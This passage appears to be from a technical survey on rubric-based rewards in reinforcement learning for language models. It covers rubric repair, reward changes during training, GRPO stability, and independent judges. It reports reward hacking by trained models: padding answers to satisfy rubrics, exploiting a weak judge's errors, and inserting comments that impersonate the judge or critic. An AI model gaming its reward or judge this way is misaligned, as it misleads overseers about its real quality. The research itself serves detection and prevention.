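The attacker writes a bad answer that is meant to meet every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, for example, it might name Paris but place it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the city's name would miss the error. An attack succeeds if the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The attacker and the repair model can both consult a record of past attacks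 and repairs. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose the better of two answers in nine sets of examples. Average accuracy was 77.09%, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one attempt. Writing complete answers mattered as much as trying to exploit the rubric. Accuracy was 71.69% when the method looked for weaknesses without writing answers, and 72.80% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric. Reinforcement learning with the repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

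Repairing the rubric before training keeps the objective fixed, makes scores from different steps comparable, and lets a person read the final criteria in advance. However, an attacker may miss exploits that reinforcement learning later finds, such as the Python code in DR Tulu's survey papers. A rubric repaired in advance also can't become more demanding as the model improves. It would be reasonable to repair the rubric first and revise it during training only when there is evidence of a new loophole or of saturation.

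### How a revised rubric can change the goal

The guarantees that reward shaping will preserve the goal don't apply when a developer rewrites the rubric, and the goal can change gradually through revisions that each seem sensible. Suppose a model is being trained to write explanations for patients. Soon every answer is readable, and the answers differ only on the criteria about technical detail. If the developer keeps adding such criteria and removes the one about readability, the model will end up writing for doctors instead of patients.

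The rubrics in AMARIS changed in a way that could reflect either progress or a change of goal. From the first 80 steps to the last 80, the average number of active criteria fell from 5.95 to 3.85 for correctness and from 4.00 to 2.20 for safety, while criteria for optional extras, such as illustrative examples, rose from 1.05 to 6.55. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a move from basic compliance to higher quality, and the benchmark results are consistent with that. But neither these counts nor a rising training score can rule out a change of goal, since that score is computed with the new rubric.

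A developer can check a revised rubric more directly by scoring a fixed set of stored answers with the old and new rubrics and finding the pairs whose order changes. Suppose 40 of 500 pairs change order. People who haven't seen either rubric then compare the answers in only those 40 pairs. If they prefer the new order in 34 of them, the revision probably corrected a mistake. If they prefer it in only 18, the revision has changed what the judge rewards without making the judge more accurate, and the developer should reject it.

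### What to log for each revision

AMARIS records the kind of update, the history it consulted, the edits, the resulting rubric and a short summary for later steps. A developer who wants to be able to explain or undo a revision should also keep:

- the training step and a saved copy of the model from just before the change
- the full text and weights of both versions of the rubric
- the answers that prompted the change, and whether the reason was saturation, suspected gaming or unclear wording
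- the share of answers that met each criterion before the change, which distinguishes a criterion that every answer meets from one that none does
- the names, versions and prompts of the judge and of the model that wrote the revision
- the scores of the stored answers under both versions, with any human verdicts on pairs that changed order
- the name of the person or the test that approved the change, and the result that would lead the developer to reverse it

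The log should also record the rubric version used for each score. To save time, AMARIS revises its criteria while training continues, so the judge may score some answers with a rubric that is one version old.

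## Keeping training stable when the reward changes

A few answers scored with an outdated rubric can disturb training even when both versions of the rubric are sensible. A change in the reward can also cause longer-lasting instability. Scores may jump up and down between checkpoints. The model's behaviour may collapse, meaning that it loses a skill or settles into a useless habit, such as answering in a few words. Repeated runs with the same settings may end with very different results.

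*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) provides a measure for each problem. It measures erratic scores by their interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) over time, after removing the long-term trend. It measures collapse by the drawdown, which is the current score minus the highest earlier one. A model that reaches 70% and later falls to 55% has a drawdown of −15 points. It measures differences between runs by the interquartile range across runs. A developer who changes the reward should calculate all three from a fixed test, since a stricter rubric can lower the training score by itself.

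### Old estimates and old scores

Suppose PPO's value function has learned to predict a score of 0.8 for typical answers, and a new rubric gives the same answers 0.6. Until the value function adjusts, typical answers get an advantage of about −0.2, and training makes them less likely for no good reason. Subtracting the batch's average advantage fixes this if the error is the same for every prompt, but not if the new rubric is stricter on some prompts than on others.

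Some methods also store past episodes in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. After the reward changes, the buffer still holds rewards from the old version. Bahrpeyma explains that the value function then learns from a mixture of versions, even if the old rewards were stored accurately. He suggests changing the reward only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time, which wastes some data.

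GRPO has no value function to become outdated, and its group average reflects a new rubric immediately. It also usually trains on fresh answers, so it mostly avoids using stored rewards that are out of date. However, the model still has the habits it learned under the old reward, and its objective still changes during training.

An experiment with a language model that calls software tools in several languages suggests that GRPO also tolerates strong rewards better than PPO. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), tripling the weight of a reward on individual tokens lowered PPO's accuracy in choosing the language of the tools' arguments from 72.6% to 50.8%, while GRPO's rose from 74.0% to 77.7%. The weight stayed constant within each run, so the experiment doesn't show how changing it during training affects either method.

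### Two examples with GRPO

The table shows how GRPO treats two invented changes to the scores of four answers.

| Case | Scores | Average | σ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Every score doubled | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.447 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Equally good answers, two rubric versions | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

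Doubling every score has no effect, because the average and the standard deviation σ double too:

(2r − 2r̄) / 2σ = (r − r̄) / σ

Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes, doesn't divide by σ, so doubling the scores there doubles the advantages.

In the last row, two answers scored 0.8 under the old rubric and two equally good answers scored 0.6 under the new one. The update reinforces the first two and discourages the others, although the only difference is the rubric version. A smaller gap would not help, because scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79 give the same advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which studies image generation, calls such inflated differences "illusory advantage" and links them to reward hacking.

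Even one outdated score affects the whole group. If one answer has an outdated score of 0.8 and the other three score 0.6, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) deals with unreliable scores by assessing each answer in two ways and weakening the advantages in groups where the scores seem unreliable. When scores are unreliable because the rubric changed, scoring the whole group with one version is simpler. Different groups can use different versions without creating this error, because GRPO compares answers only within a group.

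### Changing the reward for a satellite

In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, Li (2026) used PPO to train a small neural network to divide a simulated satellite's bandwidth among 19 beams. The reward combined five weighted terms, including the data rate, lost service and a penalty for switching. A separate program adjusted the weights as traffic patterns changed. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

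| Traffic | Reward weights | Data rate (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Fixed | 330.7 ± 42.1 |
| Familiar | Adjusted by a small neural network | 357.9 ± 47.2 |
| Familiar | Adjusted by a fine-tuned language model | 192.4 ± 71.8 |
| New | Nearly constant | 342.1 |
| New | Adjusted to suit each traffic pattern | 103.3 ± 96.8 |

The last result is poor and varies widely across eight runs, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average. Li concludes that keeping the reward weights steady matters more than choosing good ones, because PPO's value function can't settle while the reward keeps changing. In these runs, the weights changed about every 198 steps.

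Slowing the changes did not help. When Li allowed only one change per 1,000 steps and moved the weights gradually, the data rate was 34.7 Mbps, compared with 82.6 Mbps for unrestricted changes. This suggests that frequent changes were not the whole problem.

Some of the harm may have come from the weights' values rather than from changing them. The nearly constant version kept the switching penalty's weight between 0.004 and 0.042, while the adjusted version raised it as high as 0.96. Li chose the high values because a larger penalty had worked better in short experiments, where one 20% increase added 157 Mbps. But no full-length run held those values constant, so we can't tell how much harm came from changing the weights and how much from using bad values.

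The results for familiar traffic also contradict Li's claim that any adaptation is harmful. The small neural network changed the weights about five times and scored slightly higher than the fixed version, though the difference was well within the variation among three runs. The language model changed them only about seven times and did much worse. In tests that included new traffic, its weight for lost service jumped between roughly 0.005 and 0.50. Large, inconsistent changes may therefore do more harm than a few moderate ones.

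### Updating the reward in every episode

In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three agents with QMIX, a method that learns a value function and reuses up to 5,000 stored episodes. A language model turned instructions such as "avoid collisions" into five weights. These weights defined a potential for an added reward, which was only about 5% as large as the task reward.

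The researchers compared updating the weights in every episode with two gentler methods. One froze the weights within long phases of training, and the other smoothed each update by combining 20% of the new weights with 80% of the previous ones. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Added reward | Covering landmarks | Collecting food | Combat game |
|---|---|---|---|
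| None | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| Updated every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Frozen within phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Smoothed | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

On the landmark task, constant updates destroyed a skill that the agents learned reasonably well without any added reward. Freezing the weights between updates prevented this and raised success above the baseline. Smoothing did about as well, and the 2.6-point difference could easily be chance. But the researchers chose the smoothing factor after trying six values on this task, with one run each. A factor of 0.2 ended at 86% and 0.1 at 42%, so smoothing may need careful tuning.

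Constant updates did no harm in the food task, evidently because agents almost never succeeded there without help, and even an unstable hint was much better than none.

The weights changed only between episodes, so the potentials still cancelled within each one. A failure to cancel is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse, though Keddouri and colleagues partly blame it. Outdated rewards in the replay buffer are a more plausible cause, but they can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers kept the buffer but replaced QMIX's way of combining the agents' values with a simple sum, constant updates gave 75.2% success, compared with 80.0% without an added reward. The harm from a changing reward therefore depends on the learner's value function as well as its stored data.

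The study includes no run with constant weights, so the rise from 74.4% to 84.1% shows that the added reward helped but doesn't show whether changing it did. The study also doesn't test the wide range of schedules between updating in every episode and freezing for a long phase.

A final experiment shows that freezing the reward after a change may not be enough to keep training stable. The researchers took a trained team with an 80% success rate, gave it new reward weights, and held them constant for 5,000 more episodes. Success fell to between 0% and 0.5% with each of three instructions. The researchers did not also continue training with the old weights for comparison, so restarting training may have caused some of the drop.

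### How far these results apply to language models

Both studies used language models only to choose reward weights. The learners were much smaller networks trained with value functions. The satellite results are most relevant to language models trained with PPO. The multi-agent results are most relevant to methods that reuse old data, including systems that keep generating answers while the model updates. Neither set of results gives a good estimate of the risk for GRPO with fresh answers.

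Experiments with language models suggest that frequent reward changes can be safe. DR Tulu improved considerably while its scoring criteria changed at every GRPO step. Scoring each group of responses with one set of criteria and keeping the initial criteria throughout training probably helped.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) offers evidence for slow, steady updates. In one version of its method, a language model learns from the answers of a teacher, a copy of itself whose parameters gradually follow its own. Training stayed stable with this teacher, but accuracy barely improved when the researchers stopped updating it. *Cooper* (2025) also retrains its reward model during GRPO, after each update of the answering model, so that the answering model can't keep exploiting the same weakness.

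However, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues mathematically that even a tiny change in the reward can abruptly alter the best behaviour when several answers have nearly equal rewards. Suppose a model can give two answers that score 0.70 and 0.69, and a new judge swaps the scores. Without a KL penalty, the best behaviour switches from always giving the first answer to always giving the second.

A KL penalty makes the switch between answers less extreme. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the ideal ratio of their probabilities is exp(score difference / β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. With β = 0.04, the first answer's probability should fall from about 56% to 44%. This calculation uses the raw scores, but GRPO divides by σ, which can enlarge the small difference and weaken the penalty's effect.

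### Instability under a fixed reward

Training can also collapse when the reward never changes. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models as agents, mostly on simulated household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure earned 0. The agents also got a bonus whenever their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate. This bonus could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total, but all eleven runs that kept it under standard GRPO collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents learned to predict their next observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

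The cause was the same division by σ that makes doubling the reward harmless. When every attempt in a group fails, most of the difference in reward between attempts comes from the small added reward, and GRPO scales it up to full-sized advantages. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success fell to 1% or less with each. Removing only the division restored performance to the level reached without the added reward.

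The same arithmetic applies to the progress bonus. Suppose the reward is r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1), and a group contains two pairs of answers with scores of (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). Without the bonus, both pairs earn 0.8. With any positive α, the first pair gets an advantage of +1 and the second gets −1, even though the first pair started with a worse answer. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore makes no difference in this group, and the effect disappears only when α is 0.

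Wang's results fit this arithmetic. Gradually reducing the added reward did not prevent collapse, and the only schedule that worked removed it early, while performance was still rising. Once an agent had collapsed, none of the remedies Wang tried restored it.

A fixed penalty for long answers can also destabilize training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes runs in which answer length and accuracy suddenly drop together. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a simple GRPO run first improved, then drifted far from the reference model and produced very short answers. Setting a minimum length made training more stable.

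In *PAPO* (2026), the share of answers with an advantage of 0 rose from about 40% to 69% under a fixed right-or-wrong reward, while accuracy levelled off. Exploitation can take longer to appear. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), a model trained with GRPO to write search programs peaked at 0.809 at step 300, declined after step 550 and fell sharply by step 1,200, as it found programs that exploited the reward. DAPO, a related method with different clipping and sampling rules, reached almost the same peak and stayed there.

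Training can collapse for reasons other than the reward. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compares two ways of excluding unsuitable data from the update. When the program excluded individual tokens, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems reached 51.9% and then fell to 26.3%. Entropy, a measure of how random the model's word choices are, rose from 0.37 to 5.6. When the program accepted or rejected whole answers, training remained stable and accuracy reached 53.1%. If training collapses after a change of reward, the developer should therefore continue training a copy of the earlier model under the old reward to see whether it collapses too.

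### A procedure for changing the reward

The following procedure combines precautions from these studies, though none of them tested it as a whole.

1. **Freeze the reward between updates.** Keep the weights, criteria, judge and judge's prompt unchanged long enough to run several tests. Change only one of them at a time, so that the cause of any problem is easier to find.
2. **Check the new version before using it.** Score a set of clearly good and clearly bad answers, and confirm that the good ones still score higher. In early experiments, Li's program turned penalties into rewards because of a sign error, which went unnoticed through four rounds.
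3. **Limit the size of the change.** Compare how the old and new versions would affect training, as described below, and introduce large changes gradually.
4. **Score each group with one version.** When a new version takes effect, rescore or discard unfinished groups. With PPO, also retrain the value function on the new scores before updating the model again.
5. **Save a checkpoint.** Include the model, the optimizer's internal state, the value function if there is one, and the old reward.
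6. **Set a rollback rule in advance.** Decide which measurements would lead to restoring the checkpoint.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) gives a stricter version of the second step for safety judges that output probabilities. After updating a judge, the developer repeats all the tests on stored answers, checks whether the old decision threshold still works, and tests the judge again on new training runs. The new runs matter because a judge may be accurate on stored answers but fail on the answers a model produces during new training.

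Changes in raw scores are a poor guide to how much a new judge will affect training. A new judge could halve every score without affecting GRPO, or shift a few scores by 0.02 and reverse several close comparisons. The developer can instead calculate the advantages for stored groups of responses under the old and new judges and compare them. An average difference of 0.3 might be a reasonable starting limit, but it needs testing for each task. Bahrpeyma found no general rule for how fast a reward can change without destabilising the learner.

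If the old and new versions of the reward differ too much, the developer can mix them, giving the new one a weight of 25%, then 50%, 75% and 100%. This requires two judgements of every answer during the transition. It also offers little protection when the old version gives every answer in a group the same score, because the new version then determines all the advantages, even at a weight of 25%.

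For the rollback rule, suppose the model solves 70% of 500 held-out problems before the change. The standard error is about 2 points, so a single drop of 3 points could easily be chance. The developer might restore the checkpoint if accuracy is at least 6 points lower on two tests in a row. A sudden change in answer length or entropy may be an early sign of collapse, so it should trigger an extra test. A plateau alone should not trigger a rollback, as the colour puzzles showed.

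A rollback should restore both the old reward and the saved model, because a collapsed model may never recover. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) combines rollback with limits on extreme rewards. None of its fifteen runs collapsed, although the study doesn't show how much rollback contributed.

### A fair comparison

Comparing a changing reward with the developer's first fixed reward proves little, because almost any further tuning might have helped. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing it with the best available fixed reward and with a version of the same method that no longer adapts. Replaying the reward changes in shuffled order also tests whether their order matters.

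| Run | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Best fixed reward | Is changing the reward better than choosing one well? |
| Final version of the changing reward, used from the start | Does the benefit come from the final version alone? |
| Changing reward | How well does the full method work? |
| Recorded schedule in its original order, with a new model | Does the method need to respond to each model's progress? |
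| Recorded schedule in shuffled order | Does the order of the versions matter? |

For the shuffled run, the developer records how long the original run used each version of the reward, then trains a new model with the same versions for the same lengths of time, in random order. If α was 2 for 100 steps, 1 for 300 and 0 for 600, a shuffled run might use 0 for 600 steps, then 2 for 100, then 1 for 300.

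The last version of the reward strongly influences the final model, so a shuffled run that ends with a bad version is at a disadvantage. The developer should use several random orders, including some that keep the original last version at the end. If the runs that keep it there give results similar to the original schedule's, the order of the earlier versions probably doesn't matter.

All runs should start from the same model and use the same total computation, including critic comments, judge calls and trial runs. A developer who tries ten schedules should give the fixed reward a similar amount of tuning. The final test must score every run by the same rule, because the training scores come from different rewards.

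Repeating a run with different random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) shows how much results vary by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 17 runs of each method. With five runs of each, the difference must be about 4 points to be detected reliably. SPARD's gains over fixed weights were about 1.5 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

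Few developers can afford 17 full runs of a large model. They can test the schedule on a smaller model first, but the result may not carry over. When Wang trained agents to predict observations through a separate objective instead of the reward, the method did not harm a 4-billion-parameter model on the household tasks. With 8 billion parameters, two of three runs collapsed and the third gave the study's best result for that method. Developers should therefore report every run, since an average would hide a split like this and the best run alone would be misleading.

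## Comparing the training score with independent judges

A training curve shows the average reward at each step. If the scoring rule changes during the run, the curve reflects that change as well as changes in the model's answers. An easier rubric, for example, raises the curve even if the model hasn't changed.

To separate the two effects, a developer can save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint, then score all of them with every version of the reward. A judge that the developer never uses for training should score them too.

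### Rescoring saved answers

In this invented run, the developer changed the reward after steps 200 and 400. The training curve showed the scores in bold at the time.

| Answers saved at | Reward version 1 | Reward version 2 | Reward version 3 | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | **0.60** | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Step 400 | 0.66 | **0.64** | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Step 600 | 0.63 | 0.66 | **0.82** | 0.54 |

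The model improved in the first interval and probably got worse in the second, even though the training score rose from 0.60 to 0.64 and then to 0.82. Version 2 was stricter than version 1, so the training score rose by only 0.04 in the first interval, although the model gained 0.12 under version 2. Version 3 was more lenient and gave the step-400 answers 0.75 instead of 0.64, which accounts for 0.11 of the 0.18 rise in the second interval. The other 0.07 came from changes in the answers, but the independent score fell from 0.61 to 0.54, so the model had probably learned to score higher under version 3 without writing better answers.

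Only changes within a column are meaningful, because the independent judge may simply be stricter and give lower scores. The judge's model, prompt and settings must stay the same throughout. If the model being trained revises its answers, the developer should score the first and revised answers separately, since worse first answers can also make the gain from revision look larger.

Rescoring requires far fewer gradings than training. Rescoring ten checkpoints on 300 prompts with five reward versions takes 15,000 gradings, whereas each medical run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* took about a million.

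### A weak training judge and a strong one

In that study, published in May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the study's reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field.

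Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

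By the end of the runs with the weak judge, most newly credited improvements were ones that no panel member recognised. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the medical setting, so the problem was not limited to small models.

The weak judge helped at first. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its results). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

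A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the judge had credited a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them, such as "recommends rest and explains why" when the answer gave no reason. In 35%, it had treated something unstated as stated. In the remaining 29%, it had accepted a related claim or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were similar for both and barely changed during training. The trained model therefore seems to have written more answers that triggered the judge's existing errors, although the categories are so broad that new ways of misleading the judge could go unnoticed.

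Because the panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured the gap between the probabilities it gave those answers with and without the rubric. Shi and colleagues used a similar method to measure how much a model had absorbed hints. In all four of Mahmoud's main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training score peaked at or near the end. The measure could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

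### Gaming the rubric

To look for such faults, the researchers had the panel models compare medical answers from the untrained model and the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored higher for completeness (+1.07) but lower for concision (−2.91), relevance (−1.10) and accuracy (−0.85). Their average length had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

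A likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. A longer answer can earn more credit for what it includes. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced, overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

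The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either, because the judges were prompted to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. This may have increased their preference for the untrained model. The loss of accuracy is still a warning, so at least one column in a table of rescored answers should come from a judge that doesn't see the rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

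Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked similar gaming and tested a remedy. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the independent judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to questions from outside the training set, taken from HealthBench-Hard and from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The researchers tracked four measurements:

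- the independent judge's score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the share of overclaimed criteria, which the training judge accepted and the independent judge rejected
- the training judge's score on the training questions, with the full rubric

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the independent score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain some of the fall.

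A judge that is always too strict by the same amount can't produce this pattern, because a constant error shifts the whole curve. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could come from an error that grows as the model's answers change.

The remedy removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO still compares them fairly. The reward changes constantly, but the changes don't depend on the model's progress.

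A calculation shows why this might help. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 points before GRPO rescales the scores. One leads by 4 on a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both leads average 2 points, but the first is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

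The table shows average percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400–600.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Independent score | Gap between judges | Overclaimed criteria | Score on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical | About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science | None | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

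The scores on the training questions differ by less than a point, too little to show the benefit of dropping criteria. Dropping criteria only slowed the decline in the independent score, which still fell 16.4 points from its peak in science. Stopping training when the independent score peaked would have worked better. When no criteria were dropped, that score peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science.

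The medical improvement may be due to chance. With the 4-billion-parameter model, one run with 50% dropout scored 26.2% and a second run with the same dropout settings scored 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from single runs.

If a rubric contains near-duplicates, dropping criteria separately often leaves at least one copy in place. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes all three half the time. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, dropping criteria separately did better.

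*RubricArmor*, which repairs rubrics before training, criticizes random dropout for leaving the rubric's defects in place. A criterion that rewards the wrong thing still does so whenever it remains in the reward.

### A critic that argues against the answer

A critic can also help the judge directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve maths problems, as the generator, and to argue that the solutions are wrong, as the critic. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward is the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. The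 judge's parameters stay fixed, and the generator doesn't revise its solution.

The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. They assessed the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all of them plus 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its MCC is only about 0.40 because it rejects so few of the wrong answers.

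When the researchers trained the generator without a critic, its reward rose while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and declined far less afterwards. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

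Testing on new problems with the same judge would not have exposed the gaming, because the reward rose on held-out problems too. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling a judge work on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

They also compared checkpoints of both the generator and the critic, since the generator's win rate can stay flat while both improve. Against a critic from a fixed checkpoint, later generators won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Later critics did better against a generator from a fixed checkpoint until about 25%. A developer who trains a model and a critic together could use the same kind of table.

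Debate has its own form of gaming. Without a word limit, the critic wrote long arguments and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with a limit, the critic learned to nitpick, although one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Some of the stability may therefore come from slower learning. A run without a critic at the same lower learning rate could test this. It is also unclear whether debate would work as well for essays or advice, where a judge has no definite answer to check.

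### Biases that judges share

For essays and advice, the independent judge is usually another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. For two judges on the same scale, this gives

training score − independent score = training judge's bias − independent judge's bias + noise

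Subtracting the independent score from the training score cancels out true quality and any bias that both judges share. Suppose training lowers true quality by 0.02 but gives the answers a more confident tone, which raises both judges' scores by 0.10. A bias that only the training judge has adds another 0.05 to its score. The training score rises by 0.13 and the independent score by 0.08, even though the answers are worse. So a fall in the independent score is stronger evidence of gaming than a rise is of improvement.

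Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, a panel of three would provide about as much information as two independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. That study tested judgements about how sentences relate, so the result may differ for long answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

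A judge from another model family is still a sensible choice. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families and found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Asking one judge repeatedly adds little, because its errors tend to recur. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by a Qwen3 judge.

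Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, using a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81, only modestly better than the weak judge's 75 to 76. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. But the answers in this test came from older GPT-4 models that had not trained against the weak judge, so the difference may be larger on answers that exploit its errors.

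### Wrong scores that do little harm

A training score can disagree with the true reward without damaging training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring an answer wrongly usually has little effect if the score is below the model's average, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. The exception is when the underrated answer is the best one. Errors on answers the model almost never writes also matter little at first.

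An error can even help if it underrates a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all the others earn −1. The average reward is about −0.82. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability times its advantage:

- best answer: 0.001 × 1.82 ≈ 0.0018
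- mediocre answer: 0.1 × 1.62 ≈ 0.16

The push towards the mediocre answer is almost 90 times as strong, so the model may settle on it. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that a correct reward can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact updates and a much simpler model than a real language model.

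They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each instruction sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward taught both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, as in the first stage of Sun and colleagues' colour puzzles.

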